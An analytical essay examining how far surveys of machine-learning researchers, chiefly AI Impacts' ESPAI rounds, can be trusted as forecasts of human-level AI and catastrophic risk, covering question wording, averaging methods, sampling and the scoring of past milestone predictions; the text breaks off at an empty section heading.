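# Why surveys of machine-learning researchers may carry little weight as forecasts

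## The surveys and the argument against relying on them

Surveys of machine-learning researchers are among the most quoted sources of estimates of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human abilities and how likely it is to end in catastrophe. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among people who publish at leading AI venues. Analysts commonly treat the results as expert forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists the 2023 survey's date for human-level AI among its key findings and says the strength of such surveys is that respondents have direct knowledge of technical progress.

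Critics doubt that researchers' technical knowledge helps them much in forecasting AI. Someone can know a great deal about training a language model and still have little idea what such models will do in 2050. If they are right, the survey answers are poor evidence of what will happen, even though they are good evidence of what the profession believes.

### Who answers, and where the dates come from

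AI Impacts invites every researcher it can reach who published a peer-reviewed AI paper at certain venues in the previous year. It does not choose them by reputation or test whether they can forecast. In 2022 the venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people answered. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal, wrote to around 20,000 researchers and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the group paid people to take part.

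The questions about human-level AI come in two versions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which reports on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which machines, working without help, can do any task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which machines could carry out any occupation better than people and at lower cost. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

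Half the respondents get fixed-probabilities questions: they name the number of years until the chance of the event reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get fixed-years questions, and give the chance that the event will have happened within, usually, 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way each person supplies three points. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, to the three points and then average the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that HLMI arrives by year t, the group's forecast is

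F(t) = (1/n) · Σ Fᵢ(t),

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5.

That date comes from the averaged curve, which mixes each person's own uncertainty with the disagreement between people. It is not the median researcher's estimate, though people often call it that. If half the respondents were certain of 2030 and half were certain of 2100, the group forecast would reach 50% in 2030, even though no respondent had any doubt. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, judged that taking a median across respondents would change the numbers a good deal, but he had very low confidence that it would be an improvement.

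The 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds produced these central figures:

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

The last column comes from a question that assumes HLMI will exist. Respondents divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the mean for the worst outcome was 9%, down from 14% a year earlier, and 38% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. Still, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. HLMI and FAOL look nearly identical, so the long gap between their predicted dates may be a framing effect, a change in answers caused by wording that should make no difference.

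The latest round dates from December 2024, and AI Impacts published its results in 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". One of the round's forecasts already looks far too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reports that the median respondent expected that in about 2054 AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

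### The argument

The case against leaning on these numbers does not depend on any single bad forecast. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Skill at forecasting is distinct from knowledge of a subject. Knowing how a technology works does not by itself teach anyone to put sound probabilities on its future.
2. Forecasting skill grows through feedback on many scored predictions. Researchers get no such feedback on questions that resolve decades from now.
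3. The date at which AI reaches a milestone also depends on investment, the supply of hardware and political decisions, in which machine-learning researchers have no special training.
4. Agreement among such researchers, or an average of their answers, is therefore weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive or what it will do.

Grace and colleagues, who run the survey, accept much of this. They write in their introduction that the respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and may lack both general forecasting skill and expertise in the non-technical factors that shape AI's path. But they think researchers' familiarity with the technology still equips them to make educated guesses, which are one source of evidence among others.

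Émile Torres, a philosopher then at Case Western Reserve University, said after the 2023 results came out that polls of this kind "don't have a good track record", according to the news site Breezy Scroll. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had earlier offered a reason to expect poor results. They compared the task of predicting when human-level AI will arrive with the conditions under which psychologists have found expert judgement to be good, and found that it lacked most of them, most importantly feedback.

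### What the study of expertise supports

The best-known evidence that people can know a subject well without forecasting it well is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Starting in the 1980s, Tetlock, a psychologist, recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. He asked them for probabilities on questions inside and outside their fields. For a typical question, they estimated how likely something was to stay the same, increase, or decrease. By 2003 he had collected more than 82,000 probability estimates to check against events. He scored the experts' calibration, which is how closely their probabilities matched how often the events happened. Events given a 50% probability, for example, should happen about half the time. He also scored whether the experts gave higher probabilities to the things that happened than to the things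 that didn't.

The average expert did about as well as someone who gave every outcome the same probability. Simple rules that extrapolated the recent past did better. Specialists barely outperformed well-informed people from other fields. This last finding matters most here because it suggests that, beyond a certain point, knowing more about a subject adds little accuracy. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner, Tetlock noted that the experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance by about five years out, and ESPAI's main questions cover much longer periods.

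Tetlock's experts did, however, clearly beat undergraduates who had read only a short briefing, so his results do not show that knowledge is worthless. Some experts also did consistently better than others, mainly those who drew on many ideas and revised them readily rather than fitting everything to one big theory. Tetlock asked about elections, wars and economies, and did not study AI researchers, so applying his findings to a technology whose inputs and test scores follow measurable trends relies on analogy.

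Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, but they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on when experience produces judgement worth trusting. The environment must be regular enough to contain stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next, and the person must have had long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. A nurse on a ward for newborns can learn to sense an infection before tests confirm it because both requirements are met. Long-range political forecasting meets neither. Kahneman and Klein also warned that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the requirements are met, and that professionals are often expert at some parts of their work and not at others.

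That last observation fits machine-learning researchers well. They learn within hours or weeks whether a training method worked, so their hunches about the next experiment may be very good. But no researcher has ever seen HLMI arrive. Few have studied the subject either. When the 2023 survey asked how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only about one in ten chose the highest option, which described the topic as a particular interest.

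The Kahneman and Klein conditions apply to intuitive judgements, and the questionnaire leaves little room for any other kind, since it takes about a quarter of an hour and covers many topics. Some researchers surely do reason explicitly about dates, for instance from trends in computing power, and the conditions don't cover that reasoning.

The claim about money, hardware and politics is slightly too broad for the HLMI question. Respondents are told to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. These instructions exclude some political factors from the forecast, such as a war that halts research or a law against replacing workers, but not investment or chip supply. The claim is stronger for the questions about extinction, since the answer depends on what governments and companies do with the technology over many decades.

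The size of the survey does not repair any of this. Averaging many answers cancels the errors that differ from person to person and leaves the errors that everyone shares, and researchers who read the same papers and use the same systems will share a good many. If each person's error has standard deviation σ, and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n answers is

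ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

The second term shrinks toward zero as n grows, but the first doesn't change. To use invented numbers, if individual errors had a standard deviation of 20 years and a correlation of 0.3, the error in the average of 2,778 answers would still have a standard deviation of about 11 years. Grace and colleagues explain that the confidence band around their 2023 forecast is narrower because a larger sample gives a better estimate of average opinion, and that respondents' views had not converged.

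### Where the inference is open to challenge

Someone can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, or at least its stronger versions. The premises support the claim that nobody has shown researchers to be reliable at this task, but not the claim that their answers carry no information. An answer is informative if people are more likely to give it when it is true than when it is false. If researchers are twice as likely to name early dates when HLMI is coming early as when it is not, a reader who began at even odds should raise the probability of early HLMI to two in three after seeing them name early dates. The argument gives reasons to think this ratio is modest, but no reason to think it is exactly one, the value at which the answers would carry no information.

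The lack of feedback also affects some questions more than others. Besides HLMI and FAOL, the 2023 survey asked about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and building a payment-processing website. Respondents gave all but six of these at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Forecasts over that period can be scored against what happens, and a good record on them would be some reason, though not a conclusive one, to take the longer forecasts more seriously.

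A decision-maker needs some estimate, so a source should be judged against the alternatives. The leading alternative is superforecasters, people selected for an accurate record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or so. They have forecasting practice that researchers lack, but only on short horizons, and they too have no scored record on events thirty years away. The Forecasting Research Institute has compared them with subject experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 and, since 2025, in a repeated survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Todd found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026 by more than AI experts did.

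Formal models are another alternative, but their forecasts vary widely. Among those that Grace and colleagues list, the median date for human-level or similarly transformative AI ranges from 2052, for a model based on the computation in biological brains, to after the year 3000, for one based on the number of insights still needed.

### Grace's defence of asking researchers

Grace answered the general objection in October 2025, writing for AI Impacts. She took the criticism to be that even AI experts have no valid technical basis for predicting AI's future. She did not try to show that they have one, but gave two reasons why their guesses are still worth hearing.

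One argument for using the surveys anyway is that policy already rests on guesses. A government that decides whether to speed up or regulate a technology is guessing at the size of the benefits and harms, even if it never writes the guess down. Grace agrees that trustworthy quantitative models would be better. Where none exist, she argues, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people will often beat the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision.

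This argument is plausible, and it answers critics who would replace the survey with nothing. It is weaker against those who would replace it with another source, since an official's private hunch is a low bar for comparison. It also assumes that people who know more about AI make better guesses about its future, which is the point in dispute. Tetlock's results give that assumption some support, because undergraduates forecast worse than better-informed people. But his specialists did hardly better than informed outsiders, which suggests that additional knowledge soon stops helping.

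Her other reason holds even if researchers forecast poorly. The surveys are good evidence of what researchers think, and they refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about it as a threat to human existence. That claim would be reassuring to the public if it were true. A median estimate of 5% for an outcome as bad as extinction may be badly wrong as a forecast, but it still shows that confidence in safety is not the field's default view.

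It is less clear how worried researchers are. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes another survey, which collected thousands of written responses. The researcher who coded most of them found concerns "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than talk of extinction suggests. The two findings can both be true, since a person may put 5% on a disaster when asked but never bring it up unprompted. ESPAI's own results are similar. In 2023, the spread of false information was the scenario that the most respondents (86%) thought deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 55% said that people's worries about future AI risks stem largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

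Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She calls them rough estimates and says they should more often prompt urgent and more careful analysis than action on the exact figures. She is therefore close to her critics on how far to trust a date such as 2047. They disagree about whether a rough estimate from the surveyed researchers is better than what a reader would otherwise use.

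## How the answers change with the wording and the sample

In each round of ESPAI, AI Impacts checks its forecasts by writing more than one version of the question on several topics and giving each version to a different random group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if researchers held settled views, every group would give much the same answer. The groups' dates for human-level AI differ by decades. Their estimates of extinction risk are much closer, though every version of that question asked for a percentage.

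### Tasks and occupations

The answers differ most between the HLMI and FAOL questions. The 50% date for FAOL was later than the one for HLMI by 75 years in the 2016 round, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023.

This is the wrong way round. An occupation is made up of tasks: a surgeon examines patients, plans operations, cuts, stitches and copes with surprises. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these, and so presumably the job. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, and for any year t

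P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t).

Different people answered the two questions, so the contradiction is between the groups, and no individual broke this rule. The 2023 forecasts are based on 1,714 respondents for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. Researchers who saw both questions side by side might well make their answers consistent, but the surveys don't show which date they would change.

The gap is already there in the raw answers, before any statistical processing. Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts gives these medians for the 2023 round:

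| What AI Impacts asked for | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents gave distant dates for FAOL in 2016 as well as in 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 survey, reports median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for the same three probabilities.

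Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. It may be only a framing effect, or respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. The HLMI question also included an assumption that the FAOL question did not, that science continues without major disruption. And before the FAOL question, respondents had to predict the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

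The instruction about disruption cannot plausibly explain so much. On average, respondents gave HLMI a 35% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 12% chance. If HLMI brings FAOL with it, then

P(FAOL) ≥ P(no disruption) × P(HLMI, given no disruption),

so 0.12 ≥ P(no disruption) × 0.35, and the chance of no disruption is at most about one in three. Respondents would have to think it about 65% likely that some disaster will derail science within two decades. The run-up to the FAOL question looks like a better suspect, since someone who has just pictured the last job to go has a hard case in mind. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents about FAOL without the preamble.

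The HLMI answers could also be the ones in error. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *AI Impacts Survey* that the definition sets a very high bar because it covers all tasks, not only intellectual ones. Respondents who took "machine intelligence" to mean a very clever program that can't do physical work would give dates too early for the question asked.

The FAOL and HLMI questions both exclude adoption, but other readers have explained the later FAOL date as if the FAOL question included it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would be a good reason for a later date if the question asked about deployment.

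Articles that cite the survey usually leave out the date for full automation of labor (FAOL). Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and one gave both. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace acknowledged that the headline date "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers.

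A third kind of question gives some support to the earlier date. AI Impacts asked respondents what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Projecting that pace forward, Grace and colleagues got a median of 19 more years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. However, the projection does not account for any acceleration, and it covers one research area at a time, so reaching human level in every area could take much longer than in the typical one.

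### Naming the year or naming the probability

The form of the question also has a large effect. In 2023 the fixed-years group, who gave probabilities for stated years, put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while the fixed-probabilities group put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues found that fixed-years questions produced later predictions in all three rounds.

The raw medians also show the doubling. One form of the question gives HLMI a 10% chance at 5 years and a 50% chance at 20 years, while the other gives those chances at 10 and 40 years. Narrower questions show the same pattern. When asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. But among people asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, Adamczewski found that about 85% named a year before 2043.

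It is not obvious which form to trust. A list of years may lead people to assume the answer lies within it, and a request for a year may lead them to imagine the event happening. Both explanations are guesses, and neither shows whether 17 or 34 is closer to the truth.

A survey on a different subject suggests that the gap is not inevitable. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it would feel like something to be that system. Forecasts from the two question forms did not differ significantly (p = 0.88), though the test appears to pool researchers with the public.

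The researchers' raw medians still don't match everywhere. Those given fixed dates put the chance at 70% by 2100, while those given fixed probabilities said it would reach 90% in 2100. Part of this gap may arise because the fixed-probabilities group could not answer "never". Elsewhere in the survey, the median researcher put a 10% chance on "never", and anyone who puts it above 10% cannot truthfully name a year when the probability reaches 90%. The two forms agree fairly well for earlier dates, with the fixed-dates group giving a 25% chance by 2034 and the fixed-probabilities group giving 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. So the doubling in ESPAI may depend on the subject or on the dates offered, and a correction factor derived from it would not carry over to other surveys.

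### From three answers to one date

Between the raw answers and a headline such as 2047 stand two steps of calculation, and either could in principle distort the result. Take an invented respondent who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. These three points leave every other year blank. Grace and colleagues fill in the rest with a gamma curve,

F(t) = 1/(Γ(k)θᵏ) · ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx,

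where k sets the shape, θ sets the scale in years, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability come to one. They choose k and θ so as to minimise the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the respondent's three probabilities. In this case k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 work well: the curve gives 10%, 50% and 88%.

A more sceptical colleague might have a curve that reaches 18% after 20 years and 39% after 50, and passes 50% only after 69. Averaging the two curves year by year gives 34% after 20 years and 64% after 50. The averaged curve passes 50% after about 33 years, much closer to the first respondent's 20 years than to the colleague's 69. AI Impacts enters an answer of "never" as 100 million years, so people who give that answer lower the average almost permanently.

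Adamczewski changed each step to see how the combined forecast would change. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally cannot pass through three points, and he judged the fit extremely poor for more than 15% of the data. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Yet when he used curves that pass through all three points exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

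Replacing the mean with the median changed much more. He also merged the HLMI and FAOL answers, with equal weight, because he considered them two wordings of one question. The result was a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. In the original analysis, the HLMI curve reached 20% in 2031, and the FAOL curve did not reach 80% until 2843.

No method of averaging can make up for how widely individual answers differ. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near one, so a figure in the middle matches almost nobody's answer. Some respondents also struggled with the format. In 2023, Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 people, about 7% of those who answered these questions, because they gave lower probabilities for later years. The probability that an event has happened by a given year cannot be lower for a later year.

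### The wording of the extinction questions

Answers about risk vary much less with the wording. In 2023, every respondent got a question about "extremely bad" outcomes and one of three others. The first was about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The third was the same as the first but added "within the next 100 years". The median for each of the four questions was 5% or 10%, and Grace, in AI Impacts' FAQ, calls the finding of at least 5% robust.

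The medians are also slightly inconsistent, because the 10% for extinction through loss of control is higher than the 5% for extinction from AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one of the ways those advances could cause extinction. This matters less than it seems to, since people favour round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them answer differently. Grace and colleagues report that 47% of those asked the general question gave at least 10%, compared with 51% of those asked about loss of control. With groups of 1,321 and 661 people, that four-point difference could be chance.

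Results from outside ESPAI vary a little more. Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning authors in 2019. In that survey, 524 people divided their probability among the same five outcomes as in ESPAI, and the median for the worst outcome was 2%.

Karger and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect in an experiment on college graduates, which Grace and colleagues describe as an extreme example of framing. Some participants saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated the risk of extinction from AI in the form "1-in-X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people asked in the ordinary way. A drop of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million. Because the examples and the new format were introduced together, the experiment cannot show which of them lowered the estimates.

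In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace doubts that ESPAI's respondents write 5% when they mean something minuscule. She argues that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if many people truly held such high estimates but hardly any held estimates near 5%. She knows of only one observation of the effect, and even if others repeat it, the lower answers might not be better. If respondents were overstating tiny risks, those who had thought about AI risk a lot should have come across other rare events and cut their estimates, but they gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

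Her point about whole numbers is a good answer to the charge of clumsy rounding. It is a weaker answer to the possibility that people have no number in mind, and write "5%" for a vague sense of "unlikely, but not crazy" because they have to give a percentage. The comparison with people who had thought more about the risk is also weak evidence, since those who find it alarming are more likely to spend time on it. But AI researchers work with probabilities far more than most graduates do, and Grace and colleagues think this may make them less sensitive to the wording. They could test this by giving the "1-in-X" version to a random fraction of ESPAI respondents.

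It is also unclear what the 5% refers to. Grace lists this among the survey's main limitations, because the questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment or other extremely bad outcomes, and some respondents wrote in that they had something other than extinction in mind. Headlines about a 5% "risk of extinction" therefore overstate the result.

### Who answered

The 2023 round may also overrepresent people who were already alarmed about AI, because only 15% of those invited responded. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online post about the results, gave non-response bias as a reason not to change their view much about what researchers in general think.

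Grace has a strong reply to the charge that alarmed researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few people can have quit over the extinction questions. The best evidence in AI Impacts' FAQ is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and such people are unlikely to have signed up out of alarm. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely than average to respond and gave higher estimates of the risk, so their underrepresentation would lower the result.

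If people who can barely remember thinking about a subject give the same median answer as everyone else, that agreement supports the 5% as a report of opinion. It also somewhat weakens the 5% as a forecast, because it suggests the median depends little on expertise.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for probabilities of catastrophe treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides the variety of their concerns. They also note that an organisation focused on existential risk runs ESPAI. In their own survey, in the summer of 2024, they asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% of those who answered named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%).

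Answers to the open-ended question better reflect what researchers are thinking about, but they don't include probabilities, so they can't show that 5% is too high.

The newer sample is not clearly more representative either. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 who started the survey. Grace's FAQ puts the rate at 4%, which counts only the 4,260 responses used in the analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment, and they acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

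### What averaging over wordings can repair

AI Impacts deals with the effect of question form by averaging over it. The 2047 date for HLMI combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which is safer than picking one of them arbitrarily. Suppose that under wording w the group's forecast is

D + s + b(w),

where D is the true date, s is an error common to every wording, and b(w) is the push that comes from that wording alone. An average over wordings leaves s untouched and replaces b(w) with the mean of the b's. That mean is zero only if the pushes happen to cancel, and nothing in the data shows that they do. Both 17 and 34 years could be too short, or too long.

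The result also depends on which wordings go into the average. ESPAI's headline figure includes both question forms but leaves out FAOL. Adamczewski included FAOL, used the median instead of the mean, and got 2073. He defends merging the answers because readers will remember a single number whatever the analysts do, but he grants that a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable". The extinction answers can't be averaged across formats in this way, because no group answered in the "1-in-X" format.

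Comparisons between rounds are more reliable, because a constant b(w) cancels out when both rounds use the same wording. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. Even the 2023 fixed-years answer for HLMI, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. Grace and colleagues therefore have good grounds for saying that opinion shifted towards earlier dates in that period, though the size of the shift depends on the question. From 2016 to 2022, even the direction depended on the question, as the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the FAOL date moved 28 years later.

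## How researchers' past predictions about AI have turned out

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala analyzed 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those 95 put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the newer ones. If forecasters in 1970 and 2010 both say "about twenty years", at least one group is wrong by at least 20 years.

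Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions about AI looked no different from those of non-experts, rests on a mistake. In 2016 Grace noticed that they had treated a column in their spreadsheet as marking who was an expert, when it recorded how each prediction was supported, for instance by an appeal to expert authority. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. Their study therefore leaves open whether researchers predict AI better than other people do. Their finding that predictions clustered 15 to 25 years ahead does not depend on that column.

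### Grading the short-range milestones

ESPAI's narrower milestones allow a more direct test, because researchers expected some of them within a few years. A single 50% date is hard to call right or wrong, but a group of them can be scored together. If the forecasters are calibrated, about half the milestones should arrive before their dates.

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander graded the forecasts for the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey. He counted six milestones that had come earlier than the median respondent expected and six that had come later or were overdue. Only one, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, had missed the date by which respondents were 90% sure it would happen. Alexander at first found this accuracy "mind-boggling".

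An even split among twelve milestones is weak evidence of calibration. Suppose each had an independent 50% chance of arriving early. The chance of getting anything from three to nine early arrivals is

Σ C(12, k) / 2¹², summed from k = 3 to 9, = 3,938 / 4,096 ≈ 96%.

So perfectly calibrated forecasters could easily have scored three or nine, and strongly biased ones could have scored six, since that result is compatible with a true rate of early arrivals anywhere from about 21% to 79%. The milestones were also not independent. ChatGPT alone met five of them, three before the dates forecast in 2016 and two after. The grading is partly subjective too. Alexander's table for the 2016 round lists human-level speech transcription and building a 3D model from a video as achieved, but his table for the 2022 round lists both as not achieved.

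The tally also favors early arrivals, because in 2023 a milestone that respondents had dated to 2026 could be counted only if it had come early. The milestones whose predicted dates had already passed are a fairer test. Respondents had dated nine to 2022 or before, and by Alexander's table only one of these, winning at poker, arrived on time. Three came up to a year late and five had not arrived, so eight were late, not the six he counted. Meanwhile, six of the fifteen milestones dated to 2026 had already happened. Respondents were roughly right about how much AI would achieve, but poor at predicting the order.

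Patrick Levermore (2023) reached a similar result in a second grading, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. He judged that respondents had expected nine of 32 milestones to happen by then and that ten had. He also computed a Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability given to an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The 2016 respondents scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come sooner by the same factor (0.29), so their overall timing was about right. But a forecaster who gave every milestone the same nine-in-32 chance would have scored almost as well, at about 0.22.

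### The same questions in 2022

AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents. These are some of the results, with the dates of achievement as Alexander judged them in 2023:

| Milestone | 50% date, 2016 round | 50% date, 2022 round | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
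| Answer questions with no definite correct answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander counted nine milestones that arrived earlier than respondents in the 2022 round had predicted and none that arrived later. That imbalance is weak evidence against the respondents, because the earliest 50% date in the round was 2024 and no milestone could have been late when he wrote. Stronger evidence is that they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did.

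AI had already reached some of the milestones in the 2022 survey before it began. The poker program Pluribus had beaten a World Series champion in 2019, yet the median respondent expected a machine to reach that level in 2027. Questions about things AI could already do may have confused respondents, but that doesn't explain their predictions for the five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed, which they had placed between four and ten years away. Alexander also found almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) between which tasks respondents expected AI to master soonest and which it did.

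A commenter on *Scoring forecasts* concluded that the 2016 respondents had just been lucky. The commenter also disagreed that AI was predictable until mid-2022 and unpredictable afterwards, because the 2016 successes included milestones that ChatGPT met in late 2022. Luck explains the evidence well, but so does the milder view that researchers have a fair sense of the general pace of progress over five or ten years and little sense of the order in which milestones will be met.

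The 2023 round is too recent to grade fully. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of doing each of three things by 2028: building a payment-processing site from scratch, downloading and fine-tuning a language model on its own, and creating a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician. Coding agents in late 2026 do work much like the first two, so those have probably come early. To date them properly, judges would have to decide how much the site must do and how much help the agent may have. For the song, they would have to decide which listeners it must fool.

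### The miss in mathematics

The December 2024 survey forecast that AI would not solve a problem of Millennium Prize rank until about 2054. AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems 21 months after the survey, which makes this forecast the largest miss on record so far. The Clay Mathematics Institute named the problems in 2000 and, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes, offered a million dollars for solving each.

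The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, proves that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. That settles one of the official versions of the problem.

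An unreleased OpenAI model, running as some 10,000 agents at once, found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, gave different versions of it to different groups of agents, and passed useful intermediate results between the groups. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

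A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also a Millennium problem, followed in November. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge found it working with Anthropic's model Claude. Alpöge released the proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the proof. The Navier–Stokes result is a clearer test of the forecast because the agents found that proof themselves, under general direction.

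How bad is the miss? A median of 2054 leaves room for some chance of an early solution. If the chance were the same every year and reached 50% after 30 years, the chance within 21 months would be

1 − 2^(−1.75/30) ≈ 4%.

Events with a 4% chance do happen, and anyone who searches a long list of forecasts for the worst one will probably find a miss like this. But the earlier rounds also put difficult mathematics too far in the future. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems fit for top journals in 2066, and respondents in 2022 expected it in 2037. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026.

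Few other people predicted it. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one, which is an easier condition to meet. So forecasters outside ESPAI failed too, but that doesn't make the ESPAI respondents' forecast more accurate.

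### Revisions between rounds

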